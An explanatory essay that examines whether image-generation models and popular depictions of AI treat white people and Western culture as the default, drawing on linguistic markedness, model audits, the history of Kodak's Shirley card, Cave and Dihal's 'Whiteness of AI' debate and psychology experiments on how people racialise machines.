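# Do image-generation models treat white people and Western culture as the default?

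## What it means for one group or culture to be the default

Text-to-image models are AI systems that produce a picture from a written description, or prompt. The prompt "a person" doesn't specify race, sex, age or country, but a realistic picture can't leave all of these open. The face must have some skin colour and apparent age, so the model fills in whatever the prompt left out.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested what kinds of people Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 depict when the prompt names no race, gender, country or culture. The four prompts were "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 pictures per prompt from each model and ran face-analysis software on all 3,200. The software labelled 96.4% of the faces white. It found no Black or Asian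 faces among Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and 6 Asian faces among GPT Image's 1,600. Gemini's people were 94% women and GPT Image's were 71% men, so the two models had opposite defaults for sex but nearly the same default for race. The race labels are the software's guesses about people who do not exist, and it may have counted some light-brown faces as white (Gemini's faces had darker skin on average than GPT Image's). But white faces would still be the majority even if a fair number of those labels were wrong.

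A default is the group or culture that a system shows or assumes when nobody specifies one. Critics see results like Balestri's as a sign that AI systems treat white people, or Western culture, as normal and everyone else as a variation that users have to request. The question is how far that is true, which systems it applies to, and what they are being compared with.

### Markedness

The idea behind the criticism comes from grammar. The English word "lioness" always means a female, while "lion" can mean a male or any lion. Linguists call "lioness" the marked word, because its ending adds the meaning "female", and "lion" the unmarked one.

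*Markedness* (Bybee 2010) traces the concept to Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, linguists of the Prague School. Trubetzkoy began with pairs of sounds in which one has a feature, such as voicing, that the other lacks. In German, the contrast between voiced and voiceless consonants disappears at the end of a syllable, and only the voiceless, unmarked consonant occurs there. Jakobson extended the analysis to the forms and meanings of words. He argued that an unmarked form can signal that the contrast is irrelevant, as in "the cow is a domestic animal," which is about cows in general, regardless of number. It can also signal the opposite of the marked form, as when "the cow" means one cow and not several.

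Someone who types "a person" presumably means anyone at all, but a picture of one individual has to show somebody in particular. If that individual is nearly always white, then "person" is in effect being used to mean "white person", just as "lion" is sometimes used to mean only a male lion.

The sociologist Brekhus (2024), in *Marked and Unmarked*, credits another linguist, Linda Waugh, with developing the distinction into a framework that covers social groups. In *Marked and unmarked* (1982), Waugh applied it to pairs such as blackness and whiteness, or homosexuality and heterosexuality. She also noted that American texts usually refer to white people without mentioning race but often label everyone else. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) bases a test for language models on this pattern. The test lists the words that distinguish GPT-4's description of, say, an Asian woman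 from its descriptions of white people and of men.

Brekhus illustrates this with Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*. The townspeople make Hester Prynne wear an "A" for adulteress, but nobody makes her neighbours wear "ML" for marital loyalist. In an earlier article, *Sociology of the unmarked*, Brekhus (1998) argued that sociologists study the marked far more than the unmarked, and so help to keep it marked. One remedy he proposed was to describe what usually goes unnamed. Scholars of whiteness, meaning the social position of being seen as white, do the same.

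An unmarked group can go unnoticed. McConnell-Ginet (2020) observes that talk of "Americans" can leave out hyphenated groups, such as African-Americans or Asian-Americans, and that being white can merge with being American, so that it no longer looks like a distinctive trait. Which group goes unnamed may differ between settings. In *Practical Asymmetries of Racial Reference*, Whitehead analysed moments in conversation when speakers do say "white", for instance to clarify whom they mean, and wrote of "other locally invisible racial categories" alongside whiteness.

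Bybee complains that linguists now use these terms so loosely that "unmarked" means little more than usual or expected. The same looseness appears in audits of AI, which are systematic tests of a system's outputs from outside the system. Finding that a model mostly draws white people shows only that they are frequent in its output. Calling them its unmarked case is a stronger claim, because it implies an asymmetry in which other groups appear only when the user names them, and naming them also changes other things in the picture.

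Models sometimes produce the default even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked the model Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every picture they sampled. In scenes where the model's default was strongest, it followed requests that matched the stereotype 97% of the time and requests that contradicted it 54% of the time.

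### From a prompt to a picture

Such an asymmetry could enter at several points. The best documented case is Stable Diffusion, an open model from Stability AI. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) describes its parts.

Image-generation models learn from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion of them, with captions in English and more than 100 other languages. The collection's makers had filtered it with CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match. Stability AI then trained Stable Diffusion further on a subset that another program had scored for visual appeal. That filter may not be neutral either. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that such scoring programs rate pictures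 of some demographic groups above others.

A text encoder turns the user's prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's encoder. The image model then starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, using the embedding to guide it, until a picture is left, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. The model learned to do this during training, when its engineers added noise to captioned pictures and adjusted the model until it predicted the noise well.

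The starting noise normally differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives different pictures. One picture of a white man is therefore no evidence of a default. Identifying a default takes a large batch of pictures, and the default is the group or culture they tend to show.

The captions matter as much as the pictures. If caption writers follow the habit Waugh described and mention race mainly when the subject is not white, pictures with plain captions such as "a woman reading" will show white women more often than the collection as a whole does. A model trained on those pairs could return white women for plain prompts even if the whole collection were balanced. This is a testable conjecture.

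In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) calls this step prompt revision. Users typically cannot switch it off. Programmers who connect directly to the companies' systems can see the rewritten text, but people using the ordinary websites cannot. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) gives the example of "a cab driver", which becomes a paragraph about an experienced driver in a vintage taxi, with golden light on "his weathered face". The revision has made the driver a man who is no longer young before the image model draws anything. Prompt revision could also introduce a racial default, or try to correct one.

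Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the newest commercial models follow this outline. Balestri judged the two models he studied only by their outputs.

### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that AI treats white people as the default may mean that a system shows white people when the user doesn't specify race, that it stereotypes everyone else or works less accurately for them, or that people imagine AI itself as white. These patterns can share a cause, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

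To show that a system has a default, an auditor needs a large batch of pictures from neutral prompts, a way to label them, and a reference distribution, which is the mix of people or places to compare the results with. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, use United States census data. Each of their 150 prompts names an occupation, an area or a surname for which the Census Bureau publishes a racial breakdown, and they generate 100 pictures per prompt from each model. This gives every prompt its own reference distribution, but a prompt that names a county is no longer neutral.

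The bare prompt "a person" has no obvious benchmark. An auditor could compare the results with the population of the world, the population of the user's country, or the photographs on the web. For Balestri's result, the choice between the world and the United States hardly matters, since 96% is well above the white share of either. It would matter a great deal for a model whose people were 60% white, which is close to the American figure and several times the world's. Mucher and colleagues hold that there is no standard benchmark for reality, and that what counts as an unbiased model is a normative question. That seems right, so a claim that a model "overrepresents" a group is incomplete without a stated comparison.

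Stereotyping means showing a group through a few fixed traits. Neutral prompts reveal little about it, because the groups in question may hardly appear in the images. Even a model that returns a balanced mix of people for "a person" could still give every Mexican a sombrero. To test for stereotyping, an auditor has to name the group in prompts on many unrelated subjects and check what else the model adds. Urman and colleagues distinguish stereotyping from cultural flattening, which is describing a culture with the same few items whatever the subject of the picture. In their data, rewritten prompts for Finland repeatedly added snow, pine and birch, even when the subject was advertising or politics. They count flattening as stereotyping when the items also match a recognisable cliché, such as pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt.

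Auditors can measure accuracy only on a task with correct answers. They usually test a system on photographs of real people whose correct labels they know, then compare error rates between groups. The best-known example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*. As Balestri recounts, it found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but, in the worst cases, wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The companies then narrowed the gaps by improving their systems. Fixing such errors would not show what an image generator does with the prompt "a person", which has no correct answer.

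Evidence about whether people imagine AI as white has to come from studying people, and counting generated faces does not provide it. An experimenter might show participants a robot, ask what race they would give it, and check whether the answers change with the colour of its casing. The design has to distinguish white plastic from white racial identity, or the result will be ambiguous.

The harms differ as well. A default or a stereotype does representational harm, if it does any, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out rather than from being denied a good or service, such as a job or a loan. But the two kinds of harm are not fully separate. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 American adults rated job applicants, some after seeing profiles with AI-generated faces picked for their attractiveness. Those participants rated the same real candidates as less hireable and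 less trustworthy than other participants did, and recommended them less often for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment varied attractiveness and not race, so it doesn't prove that a white default keeps anyone from getting a job, but it does show that generated pictures can affect decisions about real people.

### White, Western, American or English-speaking

The words "white", "Western", "American" and "English-speaking" tend to appear together, but they describe different defaults. A white default concerns the apparent race of the people in the picture. A Western default also covers buildings, clothes and ceremonies. An American default is narrower than a Western one, but it can include people who aren't white, such as a Black family at a Thanksgiving table. An English-speaking default would include Britain and Australia, and it might depend more on the language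 of the prompt than on any country.

Many findings fit several of these at once. Dai and colleagues asked four models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for a bride in her wedding dress next to the groom at an open-air ceremony, without mentioning race. Every model drew a white couple. The example shows that such defaults exist in current models, but not how common they are, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype. Perhaps the models draw white people unless told otherwise, or perhaps the dress and outdoor ceremony suggested a Western wedding, and therefore a white couple. Ghosh and Caliskan's results for Oceania have the same ambiguity. On a similarity scale where higher means more alike, Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "person from Oceania" scored 0.77 with its pictures of Australians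 and 0.31 with those of Papua New Guineans, two groups whose pictures could differ in both skin colour and culture.

Other findings show that the four can occur separately. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) reports that Chinese models have white-centred defaults similar to those of Western models, so a model can have a white default even if its developer is not Western.

Urman and colleagues' comparison helps distinguish a Western default from an American one. They gave three commercial systems plain English descriptions such as "a living room" and measured how much the systems' rewritten text changed when the description also named a country. A score of 0 would mean no change. The baseline is each system's own output for the plain description, so the comparison does not require census data. The United States had the lowest scores, 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by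 the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35 and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African countries came close behind. Finland is no less white or Western than Germany, so neither "white" nor "Western" describes what these systems treat as ordinary. "American" and "English-speaking" both come closer. The study cannot fully separate these two explanations, because the researchers changed the prompt's language along with the country, using Italian for Italy, for example. The prompts for the United Kingdom and the United States were both in English, so the difference between their scores hints at a specifically American default, although the difference is small.

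Racial and national labels also produce different results in image models. Alvero and colleagues asked 27 generators for images of people of named races and nationalities, then used software to score the faces for attractiveness. "Nigerian" faces scored below "Black" ones and "Mexican" faces below "Hispanic/Latino" ones, while "Korean" faces scored above "East Asian" ones on both of their main measures. An audit that names countries can therefore get different results from one that names races, even for what looks like the same group of people.

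## Historical and philosophical arguments about whiteness in technology

Decades before text-to-image models existed, scholars of film and race argued that Western pictures treat white people as people in general. The best-known version of this argument is *White* (1997), by the British film scholar Richard Dyer. He writes that white people "function as a human norm" as long as nobody sees and names them as a race. He summarizes the attitude as "Other people are raced, we are just people."

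Much of Dyer's opening evidence comes from everyday speech. A television listing describes "a cop and his black sidekick", and readers assume the cop is white. A comedian tells a joke about a bloke who meets a "black geezer" and doesn't mention the bloke's race. Dyer notices that he had done the same in an earlier article on gay stereotypes, where he compared pictures of a "fashion queen" and a "black queen" without mentioning that the first man was white.

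Dyer thinks the habit of treating white people as simply human gives them power, because it lets them speak for everyone, while people seen as members of a race can speak only for that race. The habit also affects how films and photographs portray people. In *The Dyer Straits of Whiteness*, a review of Dyer's book, Kuchta explains that in Dyer's account white people appear endlessly varied and yet typical of humanity, so no white person has to worry about representing all white people. If this applies to image generators, a white default and the stereotyping of other groups would occur together.

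The sociologist Ruth Frankenberg argued in *White Women, Race Matters* (1993) that race shapes the lives of white women too, even if they think of it as something only other people have. In an autobiographical essay, *When We are Capable of Stopping, We Begin to See*, she describes whiteness as something she had been performing, and others had been performing on her, since before she was born.

In 1992, between Dyer's first article on whiteness (1988) and his book, the cultural critic bell hooks objected that whiteness was never invisible to Black people. She argued that white people could imagine Black people did not see them because they had long had the power to control how Black people looked at them, and that Black people often associated whiteness with terror. She also observed that white liberals are amazed and angry to find that others see them as white. Dyer quotes this with approval,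 and he limits his own claim to the way white people talk and write. Frankenberg came round to a similar view and titled a later essay *The Mirage of an Unmarked Whiteness*.

Whiteness goes unnamed mainly among white people, which suggests that a mostly white team of AI engineers could overlook a default that other users would notice at once. Counting the faces in a large batch of generated images avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on who finds the result normal.

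Reviewers have found weak points in Dyer's theory. Dyer insists that whiteness is racial even in works with an all-white cast, but in *White made strange*, a Times Higher Education reviewer notes that most of his examples set white skin against darker skin. Kuchta complains that Dyer wants to do away with whiteness altogether but doesn't explain what white people should do instead. In Salmagundi, a historian of race goes further and says that serious historians have overwhelmingly rejected whiteness as a useful category of analysis. That seems too strong, since David Roediger and other labour historians have built influential work on it. But a concept that covers manners, job prospects and film lighting is hard to test. The claim that AI systems have a white default needs only one observation from the theory, that some people get a racial label and others don't.

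### Colour film and the Shirley card

Dyer extended his argument to equipment, writing that cameras and film seemed to work better with light skin "because they were made that way, not because there was no other way". Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, documented this history in detail, drawing on interviews with staff at Kodak and at television networks in several countries.

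In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), Roth traces her interest to a 1995 conversation with a man who had bought a Kodak photo-processing lab. No matter how he set the machine, dark skin came out muddy or ashen, or so dark that only the eyes and teeth showed any detail. Kodak's instructions did not mention that customers might have different skin tones.

The trouble arose at two stages, and the first was the film. Its light-sensitive coating, the emulsion, can record only a limited range of brightness, called its dynamic range. Kodak designed its ordinary emulsions for light skin, which reflects more light than dark skin. A photographer could compensate for a single dark-skinned sitter by using more light or a longer exposure, but in a group portrait this washed out any lighter faces.

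The second stage was printing. To adjust the colour balance of their printers, lab technicians needed a picture whose correct appearance they already knew. Kodak supplied a reference card showing a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothes, next to colour patches and a grey scale. It also sent the negative, so that technicians could print the picture themselves and compare. Technicians called the card the Shirley card, and many copies bore the word "NORMAL". Roth dates the first model to the 1940s and suspects that she was an office worker or an employee's wife, while 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* dates the card to the 1950s and identifies the model as Shirley Page, a Kodak employee.

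The famous card was probably a smaller part of the problem than the film. A technician could have improved the colour of the prints by using a dark-skinned model as the reference, but no card could restore detail that the film had failed to record.

Television had an equivalent. Jan Kasoff, a former cameraman at the American network NBC, told Roth that engineers finished setting up their cameras by focusing on the skin of a live model, the "Colour Girl", who was always white.

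Parents in Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its headquarters, complained in the 1950s about school photographs in which dark-skinned children had no visible features. Kodak staff discussed the complaints but didn't change the film. According to company executives, the change came after two large groups of business customers complained in the 1960s and 1970s: chocolate makers, whose advertisements didn't show the difference between dark and milk chocolate, and furniture makers, who couldn't get the right colours for wood. Kodak also wanted to compete with Fuji in Japan. Lewis, a Harvard historian of art, writes that Earl Kage, the Kodak manager who received the businesses' complaints, had heard from parents before.

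In the early 1980s Kodak brought out a new portrait film for weddings, where a white dress and a black dinner jacket appear in the same frame. In the 1990s it launched a consumer film, Gold Max, which the head of the research lab said could photograph "a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects this was code for dark skin. A reference card with African, Asian and white women did not appear until 1996–97. All three women were rather pale, and labs were slow to give up the old card.

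*Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (Roth, 2009) describes a light-skin bias in the design of both film stock and digital cameras. Kodak's technical staff at first told Roth that science alone had determined the design of its film, and some of them acknowledged only in the late 1990s that cultural choices had played a part. In a passage of the paper quoted by Priceonomics, Roth argues that Kodak could have made film more sensitive to yellow, brown and reddish skin from the start if its designers had recognised the need. The chocolate story supports her argument by showing that Kodak improved its browns when important customers asked. It doesn't prove that the company could have done so in the 1950s, because film chemistry had improved in the meantime, and much of the story comes from executives' memories.

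Roth attributes the failure to low awareness and "a lack of imagination" about who would use the products, not to racism among the designers. She sees the same failure in digital products, such as a 2009 Hewlett-Packard webcam that tracked light-skinned faces but not dark-skinned ones.

Colour film differs from an image generator because its failure is one of accuracy. A camera pointed at a Black family produces a poor picture of that family, not a picture of a white one. Kodak's default lay in its designers' assumptions about the subject, and customers saw only the results. Still, the case shows that a technical standard can have a racial default even if nobody intends it, and that complaints from the people affected may not be enough to change it.

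### Why people picture AI as white

The Cambridge researchers Cave and Dihal applied Dyer's ideas to intelligent machines in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). They ask how engineers, illustrators and film-makers picture AI, not whom AI systems draw. Their paper appeared almost two years before DALL·E 2, the OpenAI image generator that brought the second question to wide attention. The paper has nevertheless become a standard reference for the claim that whiteness is the default in AI.

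They first argue that users can perceive a machine as having a race, citing experiments in which people readily assigned one to a robot. A name, an accent or a way of speaking can suggest race, as can skin colour. They then discuss four groups of examples.

The first example is humanoid robots. Popular research robots such as Nao and Pepper have white casings, and Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, has the face of a white woman. But one quotation cited for the thesis fits it badly, because it doesn't single out whiteness. In a proposed code of ethics from 2014, Riek and Howard wrote that nearly all lifelike androids look "Asian or Caucasian".

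Chatbots and voice assistants usually have no face, so the evidence about them comes from their language. Cave and Dihal quote the critic Mark Marino, who described the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as writing standard white middle-class English. They also retell an anecdote from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* about a former Apple employee who worked on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English versions of Siri. When he asked his boss about African American English, the boss answered that Apple's products were for "the premium market". If the story is accurate, someone knowingly chose to leave African American English out, which is different from the unawareness that Roth describes at Kodak.

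"The Whiteness of AI" examines stock images found through Google searches on 13 April 2020, made using Tor, a browser that hides the user's location and history. Searching for "artificial intelligence" returned mostly abstract pictures, such as brains and circuits. Two pictures showed human hands, both white, and two showed humanoid robots, both made of white material. Searching for "artificial intelligence robot" returned far more white machines, many with European features.

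Cave and Dihal's last examples come from film and television. White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, the androids of *Blade Runner*, Ava in *Ex Machina* and the robot in *Metropolis*, and voice HAL in *2001* and Samantha in *Her*. (Cave and Dihal call all of these Hollywood films, though *Metropolis* is German.) They name the series *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions.

Cave and Dihal interpret the pattern using the sociologist Joe Feagin's concept of the white racial frame, the set of stereotypes, stories, images and emotions through which white people in the English-speaking West see race. The frame sorts people into groups by physical features, links those features to traits such as diligence or intelligence, and ranks the groups on that basis. Cave and Dihal think that images of AI reflect this ranking, and they offer three explanations of how.

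One explanation is that people make machines that resemble themselves. Most of the people who design robots and write films in the West are white, and whiteness seems to them like the absence of race, so they make "human-like" machines white without deciding to. This explanation, the simplest account of a white default, follows Dyer's idea of whiteness as an unnamed norm.

Cave and Dihal accept that AI is portrayed as white partly because white creators make it in their own image, but they argue that this can't be the full explanation, because the industries that portray AI as white often portray aliens as people of colour. Western science fiction of the late nineteenth century gave invaders from space East Asian features, at a time when many white people feared the "Yellow Peril". Ming the Merciless, the emperor of another planet in the *Flash Gordon* comics of the 1930s, is an East Asian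 caricature. Critics of the later *Star Wars* films have said that Jar Jar Binks caricatures West Indians and that the slave trader Watto caricatures Jews. If white writers made every imaginary being in their own image, these aliens would be white too, so the race of an imaginary being is a choice.

The argument is effective against the idea that white makers always produce white characters, but less effective against the weaker idea that they do so unless they have a reason not to. A writer might avoid making an enemy white so that it seems foreign, but that reason doesn't apply to a designer who wants a household robot to seem familiar. Many fictional aliens, such as Superman, do look white. Settling the question would require counting how often aliens and intelligent machines appear as white in the same set of films.

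Cave and Dihal's next explanation is that people associate three traits of AI with white people: intelligence, professional work and power. European colonisers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled, and the association persisted after their empires ended. Within intelligence, Cave and Dihal emphasise generality, the ability to think about anything, which many AI researchers treat as the goal of their field. They argue that in the white racial frame, only white thought counts as universal. White institutions also long excluded people of colour from professional work. As for power, white audiences find it hard to imagine a superior being who belongs to a group they look down on, so even the rebel androids of *Blade Runner*, whose story resembles a slave revolt, are white.

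Cave and Dihal's last explanation concerns a utopia without people of colour. Drawing on hooks, they argue that white households have long relied on the labour of women of colour while treating the women themselves as invisible. hooks quotes a white heiress who noticed the Black servants of her childhood only as "a pair of hands offering a drink on a silver tray". A robot could do the cleaning and cooking, so the white family would no longer need a person of colour in the house, and imagining the robot as white completes the fantasy of an all-white household.

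These two explanations fit together less easily than the paper suggests. If people imagine machines as white because of their intelligence and power, there is no particular reason for a simple robot maid to be white. The fantasy of being rid of servants of colour would explain the white maid, but not why a super-intelligent computer should be white too. Together the explanations can account for a white machine in almost any role, so it is hard to say which white machine would count against them.

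Cave and Dihal suggest that the pattern could discourage people of colour from working in AI and make white-looking machines seem to outrank them. It could also focus debate on the jobs of white professionals even though poorer groups have more to lose. They say these possibilities need further investigation.

### Objections and replies

The most hostile response came from Sean Welsh, in Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021). He counted 39 pictures in the paper: 35 from the two Google searches, two book covers, one robot and one actress. Several of the 18 pictures from the robot search showed the same machine from different angles, so there were fewer than ten separate robots. The colour that struck him most in the results for "artificial intelligence" was the blue of the backgrounds.

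That is a fair criticism of the searches, which covered two English phrases on one website on one day. It is less fair to the whole paper, which also discusses many robots and films that it doesn't illustrate, and whose authors call their method qualitative. But they chose those examples too, and gave no rule for choosing them. This matters a lot for film, because Western studios have cast white actors in most leading roles of every kind. A list of white androids therefore doesn't show that androids are whiter than detectives or doctors, and the paper doesn't compare them.

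Welsh also objects to reading white plastic as white race, and says that a white robot suggests race no more than a white bathtub or fridge does. Cave and Dihal distinguish the two in writing, with a capital W for race and a small one for colour, but they blur the distinction by counting white robots as machines that people could read as racially white. Experiments are needed to show whether people do read them that way. The objection doesn't apply to the examples from film, in which the actors themselves are white.

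Welsh adds that the paper leaves out robots that don't fit its argument, including the androids that the Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro builds to look like himself. He wrongly lists *Westworld* among the omissions, since the paper mentions it. Ishiguro's androids fall outside the paper's stated subject, the English-speaking West, but they show how much that limit matters. *Ex Machina* is more awkward for the paper, which uses the robot Ava to illustrate its argument, because three of the film's seven robots are clearly not white and a Hispanic actor plays the man who invents them.

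A larger study of search results gives the thesis partial support. In *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) sent automated browsers to six search engines in February 2020 with the query "artificial intelligence". They used many browsers at once to account for personalised results and random changes in ranking. Two people then coded the top 30 images from each engine. On the Western engines, most human-like images of AI were too abstract to have a race, such as glowing brains and bluish figures. Only Bing had a majority with a visible race among its first ten results. Images that did suggest a race nearly always showed white figures, especially on the Western engines.

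Welsh's objection about plastic applies to this study, because Makhortykh and colleagues followed Cave and Dihal in coding androids made of white material as white. Leaving those androids out would lower their numbers, but they do not report by how much. The samples were also small, with 10 to 16 different images for each block of ten results. The pattern may not be specifically Western, because the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex ranked racially white images higher than most Western engines did. They were also the only engines to show people of colour, mostly as developers or users of AI and only twice as the AI itself. But the query was in English and the browsers ran in Frankfurt, so a Chinese speaker in Beijing might have seen different results.

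The philosopher Shelley Park sympathises with Cave and Dihal but thinks they treat whiteness as too uniform. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, points out that male engineers who build sweet-voiced assistants and slim robots with lipstick are copying an idealised daughter, wife or secretary rather than themselves. By contrast, 14 of the 18 pictures in the robot search show square-jawed male machines, several posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. Magazines illustrate AI as a solitary male mind, while companies sell it as a helpful woman. Park adds that many white machines in film, such as child robots still learning and old ones losing their memory, are not especially intelligent, which weakens the link between whiteness and intelligence.

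Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, replied by changing the emphasis of their claim. They agreed that white machines come in many kinds, but argued that this variety is itself the privilege. A white machine can be a genius, a killer, a mother or a child, while machines of other races get a few stereotyped parts. They now discussed the other robots in *Ex Machina*. Ava is eloquent and wins her freedom. Kyoko, who looks East Asian, is a silent servant who makes herself sexually available, and a Black android appears without a head. Caleb, a visitor, knows that Ava is a machine and is supposed to judge whether she seems human anyway, but he doesn't suspect that Kyoko is a machine too. Cave and Dihal think this is because a mute and obedient Asian woman fits a stereotype he already has.

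The revised claim is better than the original because it follows directly from Dyer, accounts for films with mixed casts, and could be tested by listing the roles of all the artificial characters in a large sample of films. Nobody in this exchange made such a list, and without one the two sides can read the same picture in opposite ways. Park sees Arnold Schwarzenegger's huge body in *The Terminator* as a sign of dark savagery, the opposite of ideal whiteness. Cave and Dihal, following Dyer, see a body built by discipline and planning, and so a triumph of the white mind. Both readings are plausible, and neither paper gives a way to decide between them.

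Park agrees with Cave and Dihal that casting more actors of colour would not be enough. Darth Vader, for example, has the voice of a Black actor but is the villain. In 2020, the ethicist Robert Sparrow described the resulting dilemma for designers. If they make all robots white, they leave everyone else out, but if they make robots in other colours, they create servants of colour who must obey their owners. Cave and Dihal see three ways out: machines that don't look human, stories that openly criticise the stereotypes, and powerful or admirable machines that are not white.

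### Whiteness as something a model has learned

Image generators changed the problem because they produced the pictures themselves. In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) argue that DALL·E 2 had learned whiteness as part of the visual culture it was trained to reproduce, and that people who focus on missing data overlook this.

Offert and Phan's argument starts from how image models store what they learn. An ordinary compression program saves space by giving short codes to common colours, so a picture of a tomato becomes, roughly, a short description of a lot of red. CLIP, which DALL·E 2 uses, instead turns each picture or text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that marks a position in an abstract space. Pictures of tomatoes end up near one another and near the word "tomato". Offert and Phan call this semantic compression because it groups pictures by what they show.

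Offert and Phan call the resulting groups machinic concepts. They insist that these are not cruder versions of human concepts but different things with different uses. A person knows that a cat is an animal and may also think of the musical, while CLIP has only learned which visual patterns tend to accompany the letters C-A-T.

In their view, race survives this process intact, even though the numbers carry no history or ideology. They cite a test by Luccioni and colleagues in which DALL·E 2 drew people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "director". They also point to OpenAI's first remedy, which added words to users' prompts without changing the model. They call whiteness a latent feature because it shapes what the model draws, although nobody labelled it or put it into the model as a rule.

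Offert and Phan attribute such results to the model's "accuracy" rather than to statistical error. Western museums, stock-photo sites and film studios have centred on white people, and a model that learns their pictures faithfully will do the same. The more common explanation is that the training set contains too few pictures of some groups and so gives the model a distorted view of the world, which engineers should correct by adding what is missing.

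They have practical objections to the data explanation too. Training sets have become so large that researchers can explore them only with search tools, and the main tool for LAION, the public collection behind Stable Diffusion, runs on CLIP. A critic who searches LAION for bias therefore relies on a model that may share that bias. They wrongly say that CLIP learned from LAION. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own unpublished collection, and LAION's makers later used CLIP as a filter. This mistake does not weaken their argument, since outsiders can inspect an unpublished collection even less. They also object that a critic who lists missing pictures for a company to add accepts the company's premise that a big enough dataset could be a complete picture of the world.

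The contrast between "inaccurate" and "accurate" is overstated, because accuracy depends on the reference distribution. A model can closely match the pictures in Western archives and still be far from representing the world's population. A model that learns whiteness from a visual culture is also learning it from data, so different pictures would have produced a different model.

Offert and Phan differ from the others in doubting that balanced numbers would solve the problem. A balanced collection could still produce a white default if, for example, its captions followed the habit Dyer found in television listings of mentioning race only for people who aren't white. Offert and Phan don't raise this possibility, but it would give researchers a way to test their claim.

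They do not check this themselves. Their paper has a few generated pictures but no measurements of the space they write about. They conclude that whiteness is so durable that only blunt methods, such as hidden keywords, can interrupt it, but their main evidence is that OpenAI chose such a method. A company in a hurry might choose the quickest fix even when better ones exist. They also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that a model's design can add bias beyond what is in its data. If that happened in DALL·E 2, the model exaggerated Western visual culture rather than reproducing it accurately. To find out, researchers would need to compare the share of white people in the training pictures with their share in the output.

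## Experiments on whether people see AI as white

Cave and Dihal argue that people in the English-speaking West imagine AI as white. Psychologists have tested this idea by asking participants to name a race for a chatbot, timing their reactions to dark and light robots, and having them choose robots for jobs. These experiments do not show what image generators produce, because a participant may think of a chatbot as white whether or not that chatbot draws white people.

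### Naming a race for a machine without a face

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*. The two American psychologists carried out five main studies, whose plans they registered in advance, and eight supplementary ones, according to Dolan (2026) in an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*.

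In the first study, 459 American adults, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino people, considered six technologies: computers, robots, chatbots, self-driving cars, machine learning algorithms and AI. For each one, they picked the racial or ethnic group they associated with it from a standard list of six. On average, they picked "White" for 72% of the technologies. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz compared this with a benchmark of 50%, which is strict if the alternative is random guessing. But someone with no idea of a chatbot's race might guess the largest group in the country, or guess in proportion to the population, which is about 60% white. The result is above 60% too, but only by about 12 percentage points.

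A list of races may push people into naming one, so in the next study 465 other Americans typed their answers in a blank box. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were white, or about 53% of all answers. Dolan calls these answers spontaneous, but the question still asked for a racial or ethnic group. A supplementary study used the list again with a "no race" button added, and participants who chose a race still tended to choose white. White is evidently the race that comes to mind when Americans have to think of one for a machine, but it's less clear how often they would think of race if nobody asked.

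It is also unclear what participants mean by the answer. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz offer two explanations. The first, which resembles Cave and Dihal's, is that whiteness is the unstated default and is associated with intelligence, so an intelligent machine seems white. The second is that people judge AI by the humans they believe program it, use it and supply its training data. If so, "white" may be little more than a guess about who works in Silicon Valley. Dolan mentions earlier experiments in which Americans associated vegetarianism with white people, presumably without thinking that the diet itself has a race. Likewise, people can associate AI with white people without imagining it as a white person.

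The pattern held regardless of the participant's race. This is evidence against the idea that users simply picture machines in their own image, an idea Cave and Dihal applied to the people who design robots and write films. It also shows that an association with whiteness can be common among people who are not white, to whom, as hooks argued, whiteness has never been invisible.

Participants who associated AI more strongly with whiteness also trusted its recommendations more. This correlation doesn't establish whether seeing AI as white makes people trust it, or whether both come from something else, such as thinking that AI is clever. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes* describes a grant the two psychologists have since won for survey experiments on trust, fairness and job losses.

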